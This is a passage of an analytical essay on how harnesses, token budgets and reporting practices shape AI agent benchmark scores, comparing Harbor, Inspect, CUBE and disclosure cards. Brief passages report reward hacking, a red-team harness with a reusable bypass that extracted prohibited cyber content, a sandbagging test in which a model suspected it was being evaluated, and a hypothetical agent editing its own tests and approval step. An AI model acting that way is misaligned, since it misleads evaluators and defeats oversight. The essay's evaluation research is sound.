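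The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine, because reward hacking can inflate a score. In a test of GPT-5.4 by the nonprofit evaluator METR, mentioned in OpenAI's playbook, removing reward-hacked successes cut the estimated length of task the model could handle from about 13 hours to about 6. An agent that reaches a correct answer may also later replace it with a wrong one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that success rates fell on most of their benchmarks when they counted only an agent's first or last answer. The lower bound therefore concerns whether an agent can find a correct answer, and a user who can't recognise that answer may benefit less.

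In other work on shorter cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A small budget affects results most on long tasks, because the agent runs out of tokens before finishing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, for the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours of expert human work to about 14. It also reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small fixed budget can hide progress from one model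 to the next.

More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models the same simple harness, with compaction and repeated chances to submit an answer, and extended the budget well past what published tests usually allow. The average gains varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
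| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already use large token budgets there. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%, but some published tests already allow 7 million or more. On HealthBench the usual budget is tiny, yet extra tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

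Feedback from the tester can also raise a score. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25.2 points when the tester told it whether each one was correct, and 9.3 points when the tester didn't. Someone attacking a computer system usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, so such feedback is realistic in a cyber test. A person asking an expert-level question generally has no answer key, so the 25.2-point gain overstates how well the model would perform in that use.

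### Tuning, unequal effort and repeatability

Choosing the best setup for each model risks tuning to the test, as Epoch AI warned. Chollet's rule against benchmark-specific harnesses excludes the clearest cases. Hidden tasks offer further protection, and they make the 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra more convincing than OpenAI's earlier 38.3% or the Strands result. Preserved reasoning and compaction are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products, and ARC Prize tested them on games the public can't see.

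Choosing the best of several results can still inflate a score through luck. The six Provider Adapter scores for Astra ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and OpenAI used the highest on its launch page. According to TNW, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at max effort. The difference is trivial here, but it could matter on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where Bjarnason and colleagues saw an unchanged agent's score vary by up to 6 points between repetitions. A company that tries ten harnesses once each and publishes the top score will tend to overstate *E*(A), so readers can no longer treat that score as a lower bound. Rerunning the winning setup on fresh tasks would remove most of this bias.

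Unequal effort among developers is harder to deal with. OpenAI knows how its models handle memory and can assign engineers to work on a disappointing score, as it did in July. It also advises outside evaluators on how to get the best results from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. A model whose developer provides no such help may score lower for that reason alone. Even OpenAI concedes that building a special harness for every combination of task and model is impractical.

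McFadyen and colleagues' method is a reasonable compromise. They gave every model the same generous budget and the same general techniques, and presented the results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. This is a shared harness, so the two camps seem able to agree on a good deal as long as the harness isn't too minimal. The compromise doesn't fully answer OpenAI's complaint, because a single compaction method may suit some models better than others.

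Results from tailored setups are also difficult to reproduce. In the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that passes from one request to the next, so nobody outside OpenAI can read everything the model had when it chose a move. If OpenAI changes how its API preserves or summarises that reasoning, a later tester may get a different score with the same code. ARC Prize reduces the problem by publishing its testing software and replays of the games.

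Cost is another obstacle. Every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000, although ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000. AISI's cyber runs cost only about $10 each on average with a budget of 50 million tokens, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

AISI uses both approaches. To track progress over time, it uses a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models would succeed so often on those tasks that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. For its hardest tasks, it tests models with several token limits, including very large ones, and checks whether the score has stopped rising as the limit increases.

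## The case for a common task format and common runners

Some evaluators would leave the choice of harness to the tester and standardize how a benchmark packages its tasks, environments and graders, and how an agent connects to them. Anyone could then run any agent on any benchmark, and could test a company's own product in the setup that suits its model.

The main advantage of a common format is that it saves work. If *N* benchmarks and *M* runners all have their own formats, connecting every pair takes *N* × *M* connectors. With a common format, each benchmark needs one conversion and each runner needs one way of reading the result, which makes *N* + *M* pieces of work. The AI Alliance, a group of researchers and engineers from different organisations, counts 307 published agent benchmarks. Connecting them all to five runners would take 1,535 connectors without a common format, compared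 with 312 pieces of work with one.

*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) calls this repeated work an "integration tax". *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. At that rate, 1,535 connectors would take one person about 30 years, and 312 would take about 6. The real saving would be smaller, because few testers want all 307 benchmarks, and a conversion that must work in every runner takes more care than a connector for a single runner.

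Agent developers would save work too. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) points out that a developer's integration work now grows with the number of benchmarks, but a common interface would let the developer connect the agent just once.

These costs affect which results exist. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had ever been run with the same harness on four or more of the models they wanted to compare.

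A common format is hard to design because benchmarks need such different things. SWE-bench needs a small, fresh container for each task. WebArena needs a set of websites that all its tasks share. OSWorld needs a full desktop computer with more than 20 GB of memory per agent. GAIA supplies questions and files but leaves the tester to build the search tools.

### One Harbor task, from its files to a score

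Harbor comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, people had begun using Terminal-Bench to build their own tests, improve prompts and train models, so the team built a more general framework. Harbor includes both a task format and a runner.

As Harbor's *Overview* explains, a task is a folder with five parts:

- instruction.md contains the text that the agent receives.
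- task.toml contains settings such as time limits, memory and network access.
- The environment folder usually contains a Dockerfile, the recipe for building the container.
- The tests folder contains the grader, which starts from a script called test.sh.
- The solution folder can contain a script that solves the task.

Suppose the instruction is to create a file called hello.txt containing "Hello, world!". The tester gives the runner the task folder's location and the names of an agent and a model. The runner builds the container and starts the agent. With the sample settings in Harbor's *Task Structure*, the agent has 120 seconds, one processor core and 2,048 MB of memory. Each task sets its own limits, and the example in Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* has 900 seconds and 4,096 MB.

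Once the agent has written the file and stopped, the runner executes test.sh from a copy of the tests folder inside the container. For this task, the script could run a short Python test that checks the contents of hello.txt. The script writes 1 to reward.txt if the test passes and 0 otherwise. The runner reads that number and saves the logs. The finished run has its own folder, with the settings in config.json, the outcome in result.json, and separate folders for the agent's and the grader's files. By default, the runner averages the rewards across a benchmark's tasks to get the score.

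The author can also check the task without using a model. Harbor's "Oracle" agent runs the script in the solution folder, and if the reward isn't 1, the task, the grader or the solution is faulty. Harbor's folder layout also prevents some mistakes, and its *Differences from Terminal-Bench* gives an example. In Terminal-Bench's original format, task authors could accidentally build the tests into the container, where an agent might read them.

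The folder doesn't determine the harness, so the tester can choose Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent or Harbor's own Terminus-2, or connect another one. The tasks don't depend on Harbor's software, so other runners can use them too. For example, Meridian Labs' *Task Format* documents a package that runs Harbor tasks in Inspect.

Harbor's main limitation is that it gives each task its own environment. Lacoste and colleagues noted in March 2026 that Harbor could not manage servers shared by many tasks. At the time, Harbor's catalogue had more than 46 converted benchmarks but did not include WebArena or OSWorld.

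### Runners that come with their own tests

The UK AI Security Institute develops *Inspect* with Meridian Labs. A tester writes an Inspect evaluation in Python from ready-made types of component: datasets, agents, tools and graders, which Inspect calls "scorers". Inspect also includes more than 200 finished evaluations. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, testers can use Inspect's built-in agents or external ones, and can run the environment in Docker or several other systems. They still choose the prompt, the harness and the budget. These evaluations need Inspect to run, so they are less portable than a Harbor folder.

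HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from Princeton University, requires an agent to provide only one Python function, *run*, which takes a task as input and returns the agent's responses. Each benchmark supplies its data, grading code and scoring rules in an agreed format. The runner does the rest, including recording costs and spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. Kapoor and colleagues say this cut the time to set up a benchmark from weeks to hours.

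The HAL team tested the design with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, or a little under $2 per run. HAL is also the official leaderboard for two of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ScienceAgentBench. The team left out cybersecurity benchmarks because they were too difficult to integrate. It also ran into problems that no task format would solve. Some providers changed a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, and a change to OpenAI's API broke several harnesses at once.

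*AgentCompass* (2026) describes a runner from Shanghai AI Laboratory in which the harness is a separate, replaceable part. In each request, the tester specifies the benchmark, harness, environment and model independently, and so can change one and keep the others. The benchmark determines where grading happens. For a coding task, the runner can apply the agent's repair to a clean copy of the project, so that nothing else the agent changed affects the tests.

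As of July 2026, AgentCompass supported more than 20 benchmarks, along with harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. Its main documented use is for the Intern-S models, which come from the same laboratory, so this is weak evidence of wider adoption. Its scores often differed from the developers' official scores, so a common runner doesn't guarantee matching results.

AgentCompass distinguishes settings that change the agent's behaviour from settings that only affect how the evaluation runs, such as the number of tasks in progress at once. Under its rule, changing the second kind does not invalidate earlier results. The rule is useful, but the boundary is not perfectly clear, because running too many tasks at once could slow an environment enough that agents run out of time.

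### Interfaces that any runner could adopt

CUBE, short for Common Unified Benchmark Environments, is an agreed set of commands that different runners could support. It combines two existing interfaces. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which a model finds out what tools are available and calls them. The other is Gym, a long-established interface for training software by trial and error, in which a program resets an environment, takes a step and receives a reward. CUBE has four levels:

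- At the task level, the agent lists and calls its tools, while the runner resets the task and requests the score.
- At the benchmark level, the runner lists the tasks, starts one, checks its status and shuts it down.
- The package level covers installation and the machines a benchmark needs. The benchmark declares its requirements, and the runner decides whether a laptop, cloud service or university cluster will meet them.
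- The registry is a searchable catalogue of benchmarks, with their licences, hardware requirements and number of tasks.

CUBE separates tasks from benchmarks so that tasks can share resources, as they do in WebArena. A runner can start WebArena's shared websites once, then start many tasks that use them, each with its own address. CUBE also requires every package to include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent that solves them, so a runner can confirm that the reward reaches 1.0 without paying for a model, much as Harbor does with its Oracle agent.

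CUBE leaves the choice of harness open and lets researchers replace a benchmark's default tools. This helps researchers study tools, but it also means that two testers can run the same CUBE benchmark with different ways of controlling a browser.

Lacoste and colleagues acknowledge that adoption is hard to start. Runner developers have little reason to support CUBE until it has many benchmarks, and benchmark authors have little reason to convert their work until runners support it. They hoped to reach a critical mass by the end of 2026. Their March paper lists nine converted benchmarks, and the AI Alliance's page lists ten, about 3% of the 307 the Alliance wants to make portable. Integrations with the major runners were still in development.

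OpenEnv standardises less. Its environments offer three basic operations: reset, step and state. Meta and Hugging Face created it mainly for training agents. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced that a committee of nine organisations, including Nvidia, would now coordinate it. Microsoft and RadixArk had joined by the time of Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation, which still warns of bugs, missing features and possible changes to the interface.

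OpenEnv, which its announcement calls "a protocol layer, not a reward framework", leaves scoring to other software. That makes sense for training, where developers often want to design their own rewards. But in an evaluation the grader is part of the test, so two teams could use the same OpenEnv environment and still measure success differently.

AgentBeats, by contrast, uses a "judge agent" to send the task to the agent under test, control the run and assign the score. The two agents communicate through A2A, a protocol that lets agents pass tasks to one another, and use MCP to access tools. Any judge agent can therefore test any agent that supports A2A, however that agent is built.

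*AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-month open competition that collected 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 agents to test. With a shared protocol, each agent needed one implementation, for a total of 765. Connecting every pair separately would have taken 298 × 467 = 139,166 connectors, although nobody would have wanted most of those pairs, such as a coding judge with a web-browsing agent. The competition shows that many independent developers could work with the interface. It is weaker evidence that established testers will switch to it, because the entrants chose to join a competition built around it.

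The Remote Agent Integration Protocol (RAIP) has two web addresses. A runner uses /info to find out what kind of input the agent accepts and /invoke to give it a task. A separate layer turns benchmark data into requests and extracts the answers. *A Protocol-Driven Platform for Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports a test of RAIP on 30 examples of advising students about courses, in which one agent design could be swapped for another without changing the data or scoring. RAIP may be enough for agents that answer questions. A task like the SymPy repair also needs an agreed environment, and the course-advising test can't show how well RAIP would handle such a task.

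### A common format for trajectories

A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't show how the agent got there, so Harbor also has a format for trajectories, the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF). Each step records who acted, what they wrote, any tool calls and their results, and optionally the tokens used and the cost. In the hello.txt example from Harbor's documentation, the agent's first step includes a call to a file-writing tool, the response "File created successfully", and a count of 520 tokens read and 80 written.

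Several outside organisations have written software for ATIF, which is better evidence of adoption than Harbor's own list of supported agents. The Go programming language project has a package for reading it, and Transluce's *Harbor* guide explains how to import ATIF files into Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing trajectories. NVIDIA's *nat.atif* adapts Harbor's code and makes some of the rules less strict. We can't tell from this how many people use the format.

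Versions have already begun to diverge. Harbor's documentation describes version 1.8, which added audio, while NVIDIA's *nat.atif.trajectory* lists only versions 1.0 to 1.6. Software that follows NVIDIA's definition strictly would reject a file labelled 1.8, even if it contained no audio.

In July 2026, Letta (2026) published a rival format that keeps only what a reader needs to understand the agent's experience. For a sample of Claude Code sessions, Letta counted 951,115 tokens in the original form, 835,187 in ATIF and 211,923 in its own format, before any shortening of long tool results. A smaller file takes less compute for a model to read, but an auditor may want some of the details that Letta removes.

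Two valid ATIF files can contain different evidence. When Terminus-2 compacts a long run, its main ATIF file by default still presents the steps as one continuous history, so a reader can't reconstruct exactly what the model saw after compaction. The tester can turn on an option that starts a new file at each compaction and preserves the model's context. An agreed format therefore needs rules about what to record as well as where to put it.

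### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

AISI reports that AI safety organisations are increasingly adopting Inspect, but this is weak evidence because Inspect is AISI's own project. METR's switch to Inspect from Vivaria, the runner it built in 2023, is more persuasive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the results of that switch. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

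METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. It also expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. To separate the effect of the new runner from that of the new tasks, it compared five models on the old tasks in both runners:

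| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The individual estimates are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5 in Inspect, the 95% confidence interval ran from 106 to 1,258 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, but both runners used the same tasks, so METR also compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference.

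METR suspects that Vivaria's harness, including its prompts, suited GPT-4o and o3 slightly better. Switching runners therefore also changed the harness, and the comparison can't separate their effects. On METR's new tasks, the two runners gave almost the same results: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates to the new tasks and to chance. The switch was manageable, but METR needed many repeated runs to show that its old and new results were still roughly comparable.

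Other testers have chosen outside runners. Epoch AI uses Inspect for its own evaluations, and CAIS used Harbor for SWE-bench Pro. Marin, an open project that develops language models, runs evaluations through Harbor and stores the rewards in its own records. I give these cases more weight than the number of benchmarks in a project's catalogue, because each organisation did real work with software it hadn't written.

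### Version numbers that tell testers what to repeat

Benchmarks change after release, as authors fix faulty tasks and graders. A tester with old results then needs to know whether they still count. In its announcement of version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted a rule based on its three-part version numbers:

| Part that changes | Typical reason | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | New tasks, or changes to prompts, tools or resources | Run the agents again |
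| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | A fix to an overly strict grader, or to one that agents could exploit | Grade the saved runs again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Updated documentation or other small maintenance | Keep the scores |

Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the time, processor and memory limits, so testers had to run everything again. Two of the eight had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and two had publicly available solutions. If only a grader needs fixing, Harbor can regrade saved runs, so testers needn't pay to run the models again, which is usually the expensive part.

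A similar rule would help other benchmarks, but it would have prevented the confusion over which SWE-bench Verified tasks each tester used only if testers had also published each selection as its own version. A Terminal-Bench version number also doesn't identify the harness, the model's settings or any limits the tester changed.

### Two users of the same runner

Suppose two people run the same model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Harbor. One uses mini-SWE-agent with the benchmark's standard limit of eight hours per task. The other uses Claude Code, doubles the time limit, adds advice to every instruction and gives the agent extra tools. Harbor's ordinary settings allow all of these changes, as well as different amounts of memory and more attempts per task. Both people use the same task files and grader, but their scores measure different things.

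Default settings can also cause unintended differences. According to Marin's documentation, Harbor falls back to 32,768 input tokens and 8,192 output tokens if neither the model nor the evaluation settings specify a token limit. One of Marin's configurations sets the input limit to 64,512 tokens, almost twice as many. Terminus-2 has a default temperature of 0.7, whereas UniACE and Claw-Eval set it to zero.

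This is a serious objection if the aim is to rank models from published scores. Supporters of a common format can reply that it makes the necessary comparison much easier. A tester who suspects that the harness explains a gap can change one setting and rerun the same tasks without rebuilding the benchmark. That would make it practical to check a ranking in two or three shared harnesses, and AgentCompass already offers a choice of harnesses. The config.json file from each Harbor run also helps, but only if the tester publishes it.

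There are now several "common" formats. Harbor, Inspect, CUBE, AgentBeats and OpenEnv overlap, although they don't all standardise the same thing. Supporting several formats adds some work, but still takes much less than connecting every benchmark to every runner separately. If each of *N* benchmarks uses one of *F* formats and each of *M* runners supports all of them, the work is *N* + *F* × *M*. With 307 benchmarks, five formats and five runners, that is 307 + 25 = 332 pieces of work, compared with 1,535 for separate connections.

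Some of these connections already exist. Inspect can run Harbor tasks, and OpenEnv's developers say its environments can work with Harbor. Lacoste and colleagues suggest that an AgentBeats judge agent could run a CUBE benchmark through a small connector. Alexandre Lacoste, CUBE's lead architect, also co-wrote the AgentBeats paper.

Lacoste and colleagues are sceptical of converters, which need maintenance and can introduce errors. They also expect that leaving the choice to the market would divide researchers by field, with different formats for coding, web tasks and training. Their case is strongest for benchmarks like WebArena, because a converter can't add shared servers to a format that has no way to manage them. For tasks that fit in a single container, Harbor's format already has outside users and works in more than one runner, so asking authors to adopt another standard is harder to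 justify.

A converted benchmark also has to give the same results as the original. Harbor checks this with parity experiments. But a conversion that matches the original for one agent may not match it for another. If METR had compared its two runners using only Claude models, it would have missed the effect on GPT-4o and o3.

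## The case for stating the claim and disclosing the setup

Two testers who use the same task format can still choose different harnesses and budgets. Some evaluators accept this because finding a model's best performance requires a different setup from comparing the model with a rival. They would instead standardize reporting, so that testers publish which system they ran, under what conditions, and what conclusion the score supports.

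Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe what happens without this information. They found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After spending an afternoon on both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. One score came from the official harness and the other from a custom one, and the official harness's version label had since changed.

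### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators starts from the claim a test is meant to support and distinguishes three kinds of claim.

To show what a system can do at its best, the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. The report should explain why the setup fairly represents what such a user would have. If two systems each ran in their own best setup, the report should label the result a comparison of systems.

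A claim that one system outperforms another needs fixed tasks, scoring and budget. The evaluator can use one shared harness or a small set of standard ones, as long as they choose the set in advance. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon work as an example, which uses a few reusable harnesses within each batch of estimates.

To support a claim about safeguards, an evaluator should build the harness that a determined attacker would build, because a test with simple prompts supports only a claim about resistance to simple prompts. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts used Codex to make a harness that inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. Using this harness, they obtained prohibited cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

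Whatever the claim, OpenAI wants the report to describe the tasks, the model and its reasoning setting, the tools, the harness, the safeguards, the budget and the elicitation methods. Where possible, the budget should include the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which cost *c*/*p* in total. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time at $10 an attempt costs $500 per success. An attacker may easily be able to afford that, even though a 2% success rate looks harmless.

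The report should also say how the evaluator checked for problems that could distort the score. OpenAI lists reward hacking, refusals, broken tasks, contamination (the answers were in the model's training data or can be looked up) and sandbagging (the model underperforms on purpose). Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it information that high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but those scores alone would be too reassuring. In 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control runs.

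OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least a baseline run in Codex, so that the results reflect the interface people use. This seems reasonable for OpenAI's own models, which did worse in Terminus-2 than in Codex on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI also suggests using the command-line version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents across companies, which is harder to accept. Zhu and colleagues object that running a competitor's model in a company's product measures how well the model works with software designed for another company's model.

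### Four classes of result

In the first version of *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, Zhu and colleagues said that differences in prompts, tools and environments confound results, and proposed standardizing agent evaluation in general. The later version limits the proposal to comparisons between models.

A tester who also wants to report on complete agents can classify results by two questions. Is the candidate, meaning the thing under comparison, a model or a complete agent? And are the conditions fixed for all candidates, or do they vary? The answers give four classes of result. An example of each might be:

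| Candidate | Fixed conditions | Varied conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench's bash-only leaderboard | Each model runs on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's own context management |
| Complete agent | Claude Code and Codex run on Terminal-Bench with the same time limit | Each company tests its own product with the budget it prefers |

What counts as a condition depends on whether the candidate is a model or a complete agent. A tester evaluating a model can hold the harness fixed as one of the conditions. People evaluating a complete agent want to measure the harness too, so the conditions are the tasks, environment, grader and budget.

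A single ranking of all four classes would list GPT-6 Astra twice for ARC-AGI-3, and a reader might mistake the gap between its two scores for a difference between models. The shared harness that Zhu and colleagues propose applies to only one of the classes, models under fixed conditions.

Even within a class, one number may not be enough to tell which candidate is better. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting correctness, number of steps, token cost and speed separately, and calling one model strictly better only if it wins on all four. If model A solves 70% of tasks at $2 each and model B solves 68% at 50 cents each, neither is strictly better, and the choice depends on what the user needs.

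### A Harness Card for an invented agent

OpenAI's reporting list includes "harness" as a single item, which leaves much open to interpretation. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed, seven-layer form called the Harness Card. They developed it after finding that the choice of harness can affect scores more than the choice between closely matched models.

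Suppose an invented company, Alder, reports that its agent solved 62% of 200 bug-fixing tasks. Its card might look like this:

| Layer | What the card covers | Alder's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Container, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker; no network; 60 steps; 90 seconds per command; 45 minutes per task |
| Tool | Tools, their definitions, how errors reach the model | Command line and file editor; short definitions; errors returned as plain text |
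| Context | Maximum length, compaction, retrieval, lasting memory | 100,000 tokens; compaction of all but the latest 10 steps; no retrieval; no memory between tasks |
| Scheduling | Order of work, retries, delegation, stopping rule | One agent; one action per step; two retries after a timeout; stops on submission or at a limit |
| Observability | Logs and other records available afterwards | Full trajectory, including the messages from before compaction |
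| Verification | Checks on the agent's output before submission | Runs the project's visible tests; sends failures back to the model up to three times |
| Governance | Permissions, protection of secrets, human approval | May edit only the project folder; no passwords in the container; no human approval |

Suppose a competitor, Birch, scores 57% with a different model and an identical card, except that its harness submits the first repair without running any tests. A reader can tell from the cards that Alder's extra checking might explain the five-point gap, but not whether it does. Finding out would require running both models with and without the checking step. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of two-by-two test as the minimum for separating the effects of model and harness. Their alternative is to run every model in one disclosed harness.

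The card also leaves out important information. Its minimum fields don't explicitly include the system prompt, which varies widely between harnesses. It has no field for the total token budget, the number of runs or the grader's version, and it omits model settings because it describes only the harness. Zhang and colleagues published model settings and costs separately for their own experiment, but a tester who filled in only the card could omit them.

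Other researchers have proposed different forms. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) describe eight components and criticise another template, confusingly named HarnessCard, for putting isolation and permissions in one field. They point out that an agent can delete files it shouldn't touch without leaving its container, so a report needs to describe both isolation and permissions.

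Gertler and colleagues also want a record of changes during a run. An agent that can modify its own harness might edit a test to accept incomplete work, give a new tool permission to write files, and then turn off the approval step for that tool. A card completed before the run would not show these changes.

### Shared records that software can read

A card in a paper's appendix is hard to search or compare with others. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) offers a common file format for evaluation results and a public database. Each record describes who produced the result, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what each metric means. It can also include the output for every task, which for an agent means the conversation and tool calls.

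The format accepts incomplete records so that older results can be included. If nobody knows the temperature, the field stays empty and readers can see the gap. The database also keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, LLaMA 65B has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, because the testers used different runners. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

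Contributors don't have to fill in every field by hand, because converters translate the logs of three widely used runners, including Inspect. As a small reward, contributors can also make a score appear on the model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

This database covers results of all kinds. Its coverage is strongest for tests of a single model on text, but it can also be used to answer some questions about agents. On CocoaBench, a benchmark for general digital agents, GPT-5.4 had the same reported accuracy in two harnesses, Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex cost less and was faster on average, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

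### How often testers publish their settings

The largest audit so far, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found very little disclosure. It combined the Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and examined about 102,000 results. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For agent benchmarks, the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits were always empty.

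Developers' records contained an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outside testers, across 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported results. These figures probably understate what developers publish, because a setting described in a blog post counts as missing if nobody has copied it into the database. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have explained parts of their SWE-bench setups in prose, but such descriptions are hard to use when comparing hundreds of results.

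Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for random variation between runs.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead read a few papers closely. They scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of five topics: the benchmark's identity, harness, model settings, cost and reasons for failure. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on simpler tests. The gap comes mainly from cost, which no agent paper reported, and from vaguer descriptions of the benchmark version and of failures. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness topic, which doesn't apply to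 the simpler tests, lowered the agent average, but their own table shows that the average falls slightly, to 0.36, when that topic is excluded.

None of the eight agent papers identified the exact container image either. Some gave a tag such as "latest", which can later point to a different image. A digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, would have identified it permanently.

The audit is small, one person did the scoring, and several of the papers predate today's harnesses. It looked at the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not at the companies that now publish scores on them. It therefore shows that sparse reporting began early, but it is weaker evidence about current practice than the larger audit.

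### Objections to relying on disclosure

A company can disclose its setup in full and still mislead. If Alder tries ten harnesses and publishes a complete and accurate card for the best one, readers still won't know about the other nine. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this. A remedy would be to require testers to report how many setups they tried, or to register the setup publicly before running the test. Registration is extremely rare. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, the field for it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

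A company could withhold its prompt or tools under OpenAI's reporting list, which is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Some secrecy is justified, for instance when a harness would help people attack computer systems. The manifest that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose lets a tester publish a fingerprint of the prompt instead of its text. Readers could then confirm that two runs used the same prompt, but they couldn't read it or repeat the test.

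A stricter standard would require releasing the evidence as well as describing the setup. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing the model's response to every test item, and supports the proposal with an archive of 10 million responses. For agents, this would mean publishing trajectories, which outsiders could check for reward hacking even if they couldn't rerun the agent. But published trajectories can reveal the tasks and their solutions to future models.

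Evaluators may also leave long forms unfilled. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation they must complete by hand has never been widely adopted. Researchers also disagree about what belongs in it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites interviews in which authors disagreed over how much of the prompt, settings and model identity they had to report for systems built on language models. The number of forms keeps growing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds a minimum standard of six items, which overlaps heavily with OpenAI's list.

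Automatic records are the most promising answer to this. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines for two open-source tools that save a manifest at the end of each run, and Harbor already saves its settings in config.json. After the initial setup, each extra record takes almost no work. Software can record the temperature, the step limit and the container's digest, but testers still have to write down what claim they want to make and which earlier attempts they decided not to publish.

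The most basic objection to full disclosure is that it might show only that few scores are comparable. Ten yes-or-no choices in a harness allow 1,024 setups. If every company documents a different one, readers will know why they can't compare the scores, but not which model is better. Disclosure works best alongside some shared test. A company could publish its best result and a second result from a common harness, and describe both setups, as ARC Prize now does for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's request for a Codex baseline serves a similar purpose for its own models, but comparing models across companies would require a baseline that its competitors also accept as fair.

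## Official guidance and formal standards

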